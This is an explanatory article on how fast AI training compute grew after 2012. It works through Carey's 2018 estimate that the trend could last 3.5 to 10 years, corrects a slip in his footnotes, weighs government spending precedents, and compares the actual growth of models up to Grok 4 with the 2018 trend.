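# How Long Growth in AI Computing Power Can Last, and What Could End It Sooner

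## The growth of AI training compute and why it must end

Developers train an AI model by running examples through a network of adjustable numbers, measuring the error in the output, correcting the numbers slightly, and repeating the process many millions of times. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes for one model is its training compute. For the largest models, training compute has grown exponentially since about 2012, much faster than the price of computing has fallen, and developers have covered the difference by spending more. Nobody can spend without limit, so growth at that pace must eventually stop. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, estimated that it could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, ending between early 2022 and mid-2028.

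### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that researchers in 2018 often preferred the petaflop/s-day, the work done in one day by a machine performing 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations, just as a heater's power is measured in kilowatts and the energy it uses in kilowatt-hours. Twice as many chips running for half as long therefore do the same amount of work.

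Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, describes two ways to do this and applies both to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

One way is to count operations from the design of the network. Passing one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion steps, each of them a multiplication followed by an addition, so two operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how much each adjustable number contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which makes three times the forward cost in all. AlexNet's makers used 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times:

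1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI rounded this down a little and gave the result as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

The other way is to start from the chips. AlexNet's makers reported five to six days of training on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, or 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips never keep up their top speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. OpenAI assumed that they achieved a third of it:

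2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI printed this as 0.0058. That is surprisingly close to the result of the first method, given that the one-third is a guess from experience. OpenAI published both calculations for four models besides AlexNet, and the methods roughly agree there too, with results that differ by at most about 40 percent.

Researchers still estimate compute in these two ways. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, puts the typical utilization of chips in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent of top speed. For language models, the number of operations is, as a rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers), times the number of training examples, times the number of passes through them. Developers now disclose less, however. When a developer reports everything relevant,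 Epoch AI considers its estimate accurate to within a factor of 3. When it has to guess both the hardware and the training time, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, the margin widens to a factor of about 31 in either direction.

### What OpenAI found in 2018

Amodei and Hernandez plotted the training compute of well-known models against their dates. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. The line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months, which is somewhat more than tenfold growth each year. (The post at first gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records, and Carey used that figure.) Moore's law, the long-standing pattern that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period.

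A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early learning machine. Until 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law. Growth then sped up, which OpenAI attributed partly to better chips but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most notable results used between one and eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100, and by 2017 new training methods and specialized chips had raised the practical limit much further.

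Errors in the individual estimates have little effect on the 3.4-month doubling time. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3. If it was wrong by a factor of 3 at both ends, in opposite directions, the true rise over those five years would be either 33,000-fold or 2.7 million-fold, and the doubling time about 4.1 or 2.9 months. The choice of models is a more serious weakness. The trend rested on 15 systems, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and the addendum on just 10 papers. OpenAI picked well-known models that used a lot of compute for their time and whose makers had published enough detail. A line through 15 points depends heavily on the last few, and the highest were two game-playing programs from a single company with a rich parent. With 123 systems, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time nearer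 six months.

### Why growth at this pace is temporary

Amodei and Hernandez did not expect the trend to break soon, and thought that with enough economic incentive it could continue for "several more years". Startups were designing chips especially for AI, several of the new methods for spreading work over many chips could be combined, and companies still used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, so they could divert some of it to training. Cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit the efficiency of each one. But the largest training runs of the day used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so they concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, made a bolder forecast in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives,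 which Carey quotes. He expected five more years of the same growth on already proven hardware.

If spending had to grow as fast as compute, a single training run would need $1 trillion of hardware, the entire world budget, in about five years. Going from, say, $5 million to $1 trillion means multiplying spending by 200,000, which is less than the rise in compute that OpenAI had just measured over five years.

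Spending does not have to grow quite that fast, because computing gets cheaper. The amount of compute in a training run equals the dollars spent on it times the number of operations that a dollar buys, which is the price-performance of computing. The same must then hold for their growth, with each rate written as a factor per year:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

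By definition, the growth factor for training compute is the growth factor for spending multiplied by the growth factor for price-performance. At a doubling time of 3.4 months, compute grows by a factor of about 11.5 a year. If price-performance doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so spending on the largest training run has to grow by a factor of about 8. An economy normally grows by a few percent a year. Starting from $5 million in 2018, spending that grew eightfold a year would exceed the 2018 output of the United States, about $20 trillion, in a little over seven years. A realistic ceiling on spending has to be far lower.

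Higher spending also accounts for most of the growth in later data, though the numbers are less extreme. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, while the cost of the leading systems doubled each year. Together, these figures imply that performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.35 a year. The two figures may not cover exactly the same machines, but the result is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that AI chips have historically become 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

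Growth in training compute must end unless price-performance starts to improve several times faster than it ever has, or the economy starts to grow about as fast as spending on that compute. Carey estimated that for the 2018 trend to last much beyond a decade, economic output would have to grow tenfold or more each year.

Compute can keep growing after the trend ends, because only the extra growth that comes from spending a rising share of economic output on training has to stop. If spending on the largest training runs grew with the economy at 3 percent a year, and the price-performance of computing doubled every two years, compute would double about every 22 months. OpenAI found a similar rate for the half-century before 2012, which suggests that budgets for record-setting models rose fairly little in those years.

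### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The identity only works if all its terms describe the same thing, and in discussions of "AI compute" they often do not. Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used in the largest individual training runs, rather than the capacity of the biggest data centers, because they thought compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

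A company uses much more compute in total than it uses for any single training run. It also needs compute to run experiments, generate training data and run finished models for users (inference). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of the models it released.

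The gap is even clearer at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That count includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 at about 1.19 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At a third of top speed, Anthropic's entire fleet could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half.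 In practice the fleet could not run as one machine, because its chips are of several makes and are in different places. Still, a company in this position can enlarge its biggest training run for some time without buying or renting more chips, by giving that run a larger share of its fleet until the run uses all of it.

The world's installed capacity is larger than any one company's. Both are measured in operations per second, whereas a training run is measured in total operations. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Perhaps 16 million of these were in operation if chips take three months to go from sale to use; Epoch AI would put the figure at 12 million if they take six. New capacity, measured as the computing power of chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

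Finally, spending on compute can be measured in several ways. The hardware used for the largest training runs of 2018 cost millions to buy, but a run occupies its chips for only part of their working life, so its share of the purchase price was much lower. Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, is also different from what a company like OpenAI pays each year to rent those assets.

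These quantities grow at different speeds. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled, the world's installed capacity tripled, and the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies rose by 70 percent. Confusing them can shift a predicted end date by years. At 70 percent growth a year, spending takes a little over four years to rise tenfold. If compute quadruples each year while chips become 30 percent more cost-effective, spending must triple annually, and it rises tenfold in about two years.

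### An upper bound and a forecast

A calculation of this kind gives an upper bound on how long the trend can last. Predicting when it will probably end takes much more information, just as predicting where a car will stop requires knowing where the driver is going as well as how far the car can travel on a tank of fuel.

Carey called his figures upper bounds and added that the trend might halt sooner, suddenly or gradually, for instance if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than people expected. His calculation would therefore be called into question only if the trend outlasted the bound, and even then the fault might lie with an assumption, such as a spending ceiling that was set too low or the expectation that the economy would stay broadly the same.

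The two ends of "3.5 to 10 years" are separate upper bounds, which differ because they assume different buyers and different rates of progress in hardware. They don't mark out a range of likely dates with the most probable one somewhere in the middle. Amodei and Hernandez offered something closer to a forecast when they wrote of several more years, but they were hesitant, and warned that past trends are not enough to predict how long this one will last.

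## The calculation behind the 3.5 to 10 year window

To work out how long anyone could afford the trend, Carey needed to know what the largest experiment cost in 2018, how fast that cost was rising, and the most a buyer might pay. His arithmetic, which is in the footnotes, contains a mistake, but correcting it changes the window only slightly, from 3.5–10 years to about 3.5–9.3 years. Some of his assumptions affect the window much more, though the most doubtful-looking ones mostly do not.

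### From growth rates to a number of years

Growth this fast is easiest to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The yearly growth factor of spending equals that of compute divided by that of price-performance, and logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. If compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by p, spending on the largest experiment grows by c − p. An experiment that costs S today will then cost S × 10^((c − p)t) after t years. The trend has to end when this reaches the ceiling, C, and solving for t gives:

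years left = log10(C ÷ S) ÷ (c − p)

The top of the fraction is the number of tenfold increases between the present cost and the ceiling, and the bottom is the number of tenfold increases per year. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and nobody will pay more than $10 billion. That is three tenfold increases, so if spending rises tenfold every year, the trend has three years left.

Carey never writes the formula out, but his footnotes follow it. It accounts only for money. A shortage of chips or electricity, or difficulty getting huge numbers of chips to work together, could end the trend before the money ran out. But none of these could make the trend last longer, so an upper bound can ignore them.

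### Where the inputs come from

Carey used OpenAI's original doubling time for compute, 3.5 months. At that rate, compute grows tenfold every 0.969 years, or by 1.032 orders of magnitude a year.

Carey took his figures for the price of computing from AI Impacts. Over the previous quarter-century, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years. More recently, a tenfold drop had taken 10 to 16 years, and Carey used 12 as his slow case. Price-performance therefore grows by between 0.083 and 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. Even the faster rate is only a quarter of the growth rate of compute.

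The present cost was harder to estimate. Carey took AlphaGo Zero as the largest experiment so far and estimated its cost in two ways. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the hardware used to train it had cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used that hardware for other projects. After adjusting for those projects and for extra costs such as electricity, Carey arrived at $10 million to $30 million. He then priced the final training run as if DeepMind had rented Google's chips at the public rate of $6.50 an hour, which came to $35 million. He thought Google's own costs were probably about a tenth of what it charged, so the run cost around $3 million, and the whole experiment, including earlier trials, cost $3 million to $10 million. The two ranges meet at $10 million, the figure he used.

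Carey counts from July 2018, although DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the largest experiment should have grown about sixfold in those nine months. Counting from October 2017 would make every end date nine months earlier. The later start is safer for an upper bound because it gives the trend more time.

Carey then set one spending ceiling for companies and another for governments. Amazon and Google had the largest research and development budgets of any technology companies, at $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion a year, so he supposed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. This looks generous, because it would use up the entire research budget, salaries included, but a company could exceed it by borrowing, selling shares or buying computers out of its capital budget, and research budgets can grow. Among governments,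 he considered the United States the richest potential buyer and assumed that it would spend at most 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion.

Carey also considered the possibility that specialized hardware would make computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement. He gives no source for the number, so it is best read as a hypothetical. In the formula, a thousandfold gain has the same effect as multiplying the spending ceiling by 1,000. The government's $200 billion would buy as much computing as $200 trillion would without the new hardware, which is ten times the 2018 economic output of the United States.

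### The results, and a slip in a footnote

Carey estimates that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.13 years if computing got cheaper slowly, and every 1.39 years if it got cheaper fast. Starting from $10 million, the cost would reach a company's limit of $20 billion after 3.3 tenfold increases, which take 3.7 to 4.6 years, and the government's limit of $200 billion after 4.3, which take 4.9 to 6.0 years. Special hardware would add 3.4 to 4.2 years in either case. The lower end of his window is the company's 3.7 years, which he rounds down to 3.5. The upper end is the government's 6.0 years plus 4.2 for special hardware, a total of 10.2.

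The slip is in the 1.13 and the 1.39. In his first footnote, Carey correctly finds that a tenfold increase in compute takes 0.969 years. Two footnotes later he uses the same number as if it were the growth rate, 0.969 tenfold increases per year. The growth rate is the reciprocal, 1.032. For the slow fall in prices, he calculated

12 ÷ (12 × 0.969 − 1) = 1.13 years

and should have calculated

12 ÷ (12 × 1.032 − 1) = 1.05 years

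For the fast fall in prices, the same correction shortens 1.39 years to 1.28. This means costs were rising slightly faster than Carey thought, so all his results are 7 to 9 percent too long.

| Buyer | Ceiling | Years left, by Carey's arithmetic | Years left, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| Government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Company with special hardware | $20 billion | 7.1 to 8.8 | 6.6 to 8.1 |
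| Government with special hardware | $200 billion | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

The lower end of the window stays at 3.5 years, because Carey had rounded it down by about as much as the slip had added. The upper end moves from mid-2028 to late 2027. If we also replace the 3.5-month doubling time with the 3.4 months OpenAI settled on, the window becomes 3.4 to 9.0 years.

Mixing up the growth rate and its reciprocal does little damage to Carey's estimate because compute was growing about tenfold a year, which makes both numbers close to 1. With a doubling time of six months, which is nearer to what Sevilla and colleagues later found, a tenfold increase takes 1.66 years and the growth rate is 0.60 orders of magnitude per year. The same mistake would then make the window three to four times too short, so Carey's footnotes need correcting before they are reused with a newer doubling time.

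In the table, the longest bound without special hardware is 5.5 years. The trend can last longer than that, up to ten years, only if special hardware provides the thousandfold gain, which is the least well supported number in the calculation. A government would also have to take over after 4.2 years at most, because no company could pay for the next experiment on its own.

### Which assumptions matter

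Errors in the dollar amounts have little effect, because the formula uses only their logarithms. Raising the ceiling tenfold adds 1.05 to 1.28 years, and doubling it adds four or five months. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million instead of $10 million, every bound is seven or eight months later, and if it cost $30 million, six or seven months earlier. We could also object that a buyer has to pay for the hardware up front, whereas Carey's $10 million covers only AlphaGo Zero's share of it. Starting from the full $35 million hardware price would shorten the trend by seven or eight months.

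The rate at which costs rise affects the window far more than the spending ceiling does. With hardware prices falling slowly, spending on the largest experiment had to grow about ninefold a year. If it only had to triple each year, the time left would double, because two years of tripling equal one year of ninefold growth. The company's bound would go from 3.5 years to 7. To gain the same 3.5 years by spending more, the company would have to raise its ceiling from $20 billion to $40 trillion, twice the annual output of the United States.

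Carey was quite unsure how fast the price of computing would fall, and his two rates differ by a factor of three. Yet using the faster rate instead of the slower one lengthens the company's bound only from 3.5 years to 4.2, because compute was growing so fast that any plausible fall in prices offset only a small part of the growth. The choice of rate would matter more if compute grew more slowly. At half an order of magnitude a year, the faster rate would make the bound two-thirds longer.

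The doubling time of compute is the input to check first, because an error in it would carry straight through to the result. It was also one of the least certain inputs, since OpenAI had based it on 15 hand-picked systems. People argue more about the ceiling, perhaps because it is so obviously a guess, but even a fairly bad guess would not change the result much.

### Has a government ever spent 1 percent of GDP on one project?

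Carey supported the 1 percent ceiling with two precedents. He wrote that the United States had spent 1 percent of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5 percent on NASA during the Apollo program.

Carey took the Manhattan Project figure from a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who compared the project's cost over three years, $2 billion, with GDP for 1945 alone. Per year, the cost was closer to a third of a percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 report for the US Congress, gives 0.4 percent of GDP for the peak year. That report also gives a figure of 1 percent, but it is the project's share of federal spending.

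The yearly share of GDP is a fairer comparison than the total cost. One could defend Carey by treating a single giant experiment as a whole project and comparing total costs, and by that standard Apollo was bigger still, at $19.4 billion, or about 2.4 percent of 1966 GDP. But a project can draw on several years' budgets, and the trend doesn't leave time for that. Each year's largest experiment has to cost six to nine times as much as the previous year's, so whatever a government had put aside earlier would soon be small by comparison.

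NASA's share of GDP depends on which spending one counts. Carey divided a 1966 budget of $4.5 billion by a GDP of $815 billion, which gives 0.55 percent. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists $5.2 billion for that year in budget authority, the amount an agency may commit, or 0.6 percent of GDP. NASA paid out $5.9 billion in 1966, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, or 0.7 percent. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the peak at about 0.8 percent. Apollo was only part of NASA, and the Congressional Research Service puts that program at 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, the same as the Manhattan Project.

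Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give a much higher figure for Apollo's annual cost. Their report, which is called *AI and Compute* like OpenAI's post, puts it at 2.2 percent of GDP, or about $450 billion when they were writing. They cite the Congressional Research Service, but its report gives 2.2 percent as Apollo's share of federal outlays. The correct share of GDP is 0.4 percent, equivalent to about $80 billion. The error makes little difference to their argument. They expected the cost of the largest model to pass Apollo's in October 2024 if the trend continued at constant prices. With a 3.4-month doubling time, it would pass the corrected figure about eight months earlier.

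So neither of Carey's precedents reached 1 percent of GDP in a single year. The best larger peacetime precedent is probably total federal spending on research and development, which reached nearly 2 percent of GDP in 1964, according to a passage by Gruber and Johnson that appears in Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*. But that figure covers many programs, not a single project.

Carey mentions nuclear weapons, which he puts at 4.5 percent of GDP for several years after the Manhattan Project. That number is doubtful. Allen and Chan reported that nuclear weapons took an average of 30 percent of defense spending from 1947 to 1952, and that defense took 15 percent of GDP in 1952. Multiplying the two gives 4.5 percent, but this applies defense's share of GDP in 1952, in the middle of the Korean War, to the whole period. Still, the 15 percent is an example of how much a rich country has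 been willing to spend on something it considered vital.

The next table shows the government's bound for each of these shares. It uses the corrected growth rates, a GDP of $20 trillion and no special hardware.

| Share of US GDP | Precedent | Equivalent in 2018 | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | $80 billion | 4.1 to 5.0 |
| 0.8% | All of NASA, peak year | $160 billion | 4.4 to 5.4 |
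| 1% | Carey's assumption | $200 billion | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| 2% | All federal research and development, 1964 | $400 billion | 4.9 to 5.9 |
| 4.5% | Nuclear weapons, by Carey's figure | $900 billion | 5.2 to 6.3 |
| 15% | All defense spending, 1952 | $3 trillion | 5.8 to 7.0 |
| 100% | None | $20 trillion | 6.6 to 8.1 |

The shares differ by a factor of 250, but the bound moves by only two and a half to three years. Even if the entire output of the United States went into one experiment, which is impossible, the bound would fall short of the ten years that Carey allowed with special hardware. Economic growth of 3 percent a year would slowly raise the ceiling and add about a month to the government's bound. Carey's 1 percent is somewhat high for a single project and somewhat low for a national emergency, but the difference hardly matters for his purposes.

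The precedents are more useful for judging when governments will spend this much. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo responded to threats from Germany and the Soviet Union, respectively, and that each had a single clear goal and a government as its customer. Secrecy also helped the Manhattan Project, which was originally estimated to cost about $148 million and ended up costing $2.2 billion. Congressional leaders approved the money while knowing almost nothing about the work. An AI experiment in peacetime would have few of these advantages unless a government came to see AI as a similar contest. Funding for both projects also fell rapidly after its rapid rise, so a government that reached the ceiling might not stay there for long.

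### Brockman's five more years

Two weeks before Carey's post, Greg Brockman had told the House committee that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for five more years. Carey called this a bold prediction. By his arithmetic, private organizations would have dropped out before the five years were over, and the government could have kept going for at most one year more. On the corrected figures, the government would reach its limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years, so it might also have dropped out before the five years were over.

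Brockman gave two different versions of the claim on the same occasion. The hearing record of the US House of Representatives shows that he told members about the 3.5-month doubling and then said, "we expect this to continue for the next five years". He compared the growth since 2012 to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years, and said that after another five years it would reach 100 million years. This shows that he meant growth would continue at about the same rate, since going from 800 years to 100 million is a 125,000-fold increase, and doubling every 3.5 months for five years would give about 145,000-fold. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he also expected the trend to continue, but for the five years he promised only "substantial increases in compute each year", which growth at a third of the speed would have satisfied.

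The spoken version implies a price that Brockman didn't mention. With Carey's starting cost and the corrected growth rates, the largest experiment of mid-2023 would have cost about $80 billion if computing prices fell quickly and about $550 billion if they fell slowly. Both are well above Carey's $20 billion limit for a company.

Brockman had a reason to expect cheaper computing. He wrote that OpenAI was following more than 45 hardware startups, most of them building AI computers from proven technology, and that researchers were still learning how to use many such computers at once. The startups could have brought the cost down, while the research affected only whether a huge experiment was technically possible. To fit the mid-2023 experiment into a $20 billion budget, the new machines would have had to offer 4 to 28 times as much computing per dollar as the ordinary trend in prices would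 have provided. That would be a large gain for five years, but far smaller than the thousandfold gain Carey was prepared to consider. So the two men disagreed more about hardware than about arithmetic, and Carey's bound for companies would not have held if even a few of the startups had been very successful.

### What the trend would have bought

Carey also asked what an experiment could do if the trend reached the end of his window, and compared its size with three milestones based on the human brain. The first is the compute needed to simulate a brain for the 18 years of a childhood. The median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected was 10^18 operations per second, or about 7 million petaflop/s-days over the 18 years, compared with 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. The trend would reach that size in a little over 3.4 years, just inside the window. (With the slip corrected, it gets there about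 two weeks before the earliest date on which a company would run out of money.) The estimates vary enormously. AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest, 200 petaflop/s-days, and the trend would reach the highest, which includes the brain's chemistry, just after the end of the window. The second milestone allows for AI's slower learning. AlphaGo Zero needed 2.5 million games to become superhuman, and a person playing one game an hour without a break would take nearly 300 years to play that many. The trend would reach the compute needed to simulate a brain for that long 14 months after the first milestone. The third milestone, simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems, was many decades away, because it required at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days. Passing a milestone would not by itself produce human-level AI, since the comparison assumes a learning method as efficient as the brain's.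 Carey guessed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would be easier than the evolution milestone suggests and might come either before or after the second one.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. Many people took OpenAI's finding as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Garfinkel pointed out that if compute had been growing faster than people realized, each increase in compute had achieved less than they realized, because the progress itself was the same. And since growth that fast is harder to sustain, as Carey had shown, progress should soon slow down, at a disappointing point. He considered this the default reading. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research and discover new drugs at the same steady rate, people worry about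 the future of drug research, and he wanted a good reason to treat AI differently. A threshold like Carey's brain milestones could be such a reason, if reaching it were nearly enough for human-level performance and the trend could get there in time, but Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing. His own argument has a weak point too, because it assumes that people had judged the progress correctly and were wrong only about the compute behind it. With no agreed measure of AI capability in 2018, they might have underestimated both. If he was right about the returns, though, buyers had less reason to multiply their spending by six to nine every year, and they might well have stopped long before they reached a ceiling, as Carey had allowed.

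## What happened to the trend after 2018

Buyers stopped making the largest training runs ten times bigger each year at about the time OpenAI announced the trend. This was long before they reached any ceiling, and more than three years before Carey's window opened in January 2022. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest one had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years.

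The largest model of 2020 was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in May. Sevilla and colleagues report Lyzhov's estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero (1.6 × 10^23 FLOP) and Epoch AI's for GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) give a ratio of 1.9, which is still less than one doubling.

Lyzhov estimated that an experiment on the trend line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $200 million to $1.5 billion. The gap is much larger if the trend starts from AlphaGo Zero instead of the line in OpenAI's chart. If compute had doubled every 3.5 months from there, the largest run would have reached 6 × 10^26 FLOP by April 2021, about 2,000 times as much as GPT-3. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million. At the same price per operation, the larger run would have cost $10 billion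 to $24 billion, around the most that Carey thought a company could pay.

With so few data points, one bad estimate could create or hide a slowdown, and for a while an estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, seemed to have done so. Someone on LessWrong had calculated that AlphaStar took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have put it roughly on the trend. Lyzhov's figure was 2 × 10^23, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. The earlier calculation assumed that 600 versions of the program had each trained for the full 14 days, whereas DeepMind seems to have trained them one after another. A commenter then lowered Lyzhov's figure to 6 × 10^22, because Lyzhov had confused Google's chips with the boards that carry several of them. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, but the lower ones use details from DeepMind's published paper, and they leave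 AlphaStar well below the trend.

### How the choice of models changes the rate

Sevilla and colleagues found a longer doubling time than OpenAI, six months rather than 3.4, mostly because their data covered different years. When they restricted the data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, DeepMind's December 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time across 31 systems was 3.7 months. OpenAI's estimate, based on 15 hand-picked systems, was therefore roughly right for its period, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the larger sample is wide, from 2.8 to 6.2 months.

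For the systems from AlphaZero to February 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months. For the two periods combined, it was 5.7 months, longer than for either period alone. This can happen because the trend line for the later period starts at about one-twentieth of the level where the earlier line ends. Researchers kept publishing notable systems far smaller than AlphaGo Zero, and these pull the line down. A line through all notable systems therefore describes a typical system and may be a poor guide to the largest ones.

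Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a separate line to models they called large-scale, which companies had trained with unusually big budgets since late 2015. The training compute of these models doubled only every 9.9 months. But there were just 16 of them, and the researchers picked them out by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match. They were not confident that the large models formed a separate group.

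AlphaGo Zero has a particularly strong effect on the fitted growth rate because it used far more compute than almost any other model in 2017. It makes a trend line that ends near it steeper and one that starts near it flatter. Epoch AI measured this effect in 2024 with a much larger set of models, counting only those that were among the ten largest when released. After 2018, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year if AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master are excluded, and 3.3-fold a year if they are included.

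Epoch AI prefers to leave out these game-playing systems because they used most of their compute to simulate games and so generate their own training data. That makes sense for predicting the size of the next language model, but less sense for testing Carey's bound, since a spending ceiling limits the most expensive experiment, whatever the money is spent on.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
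|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 2012 to 2017 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest without the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
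| Epoch AI, ten largest with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI, notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |

The computing power used to train language models at first grew almost as fast as OpenAI's original trend, because the models started small. Around mid-2020 they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds, and after that the training compute of the largest language models grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9-fold a year, so someone who followed only those models could easily have believed that the 2018 trend had never ended. The estimate rests on five models, and the true rate could be anywhere from 4-fold to 63-fold a year.

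Epoch AI estimates that training compute has recently grown four to five times a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25. For December 2023 it gives 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25, and Google's Gemini Ultra took an estimated 5 × 10^25. These are good matches, but Epoch AI already had both models in its data when it chose the rate. With only the data from before GPT-3, it would have predicted growth of between three and seven times a year. Its more recent estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is about five times a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six.

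### Grok 4 and the 2018 trend

How far reality fell behind is clearest from a single comparison. The starting point is AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, was then the largest known training run, at an estimated 5 × 10^26. There are 93 months between the two. At Carey's rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, that is time for 26.6 doublings, or an increase of about 100 million times:

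1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(93 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP

Grok 4 used roughly 30,000 times less compute than the pre-2018 trend would have predicted, or about 55,000 times less if the doubling time is taken as 3.4 months. Compute grew 3,100-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, an average of 2.8-fold a year, including the pause after AlphaGo Zero. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, it grew about 4.2-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

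The gap kept widening even with four- or fivefold growth each year, because the trend was more than tenfold a year.

| Model | Date | Estimated FLOP | FLOP on the 2018 trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^25 | 250-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^28 | 3,000-fold |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^29 | 7,000-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^31 | 32,000-fold |

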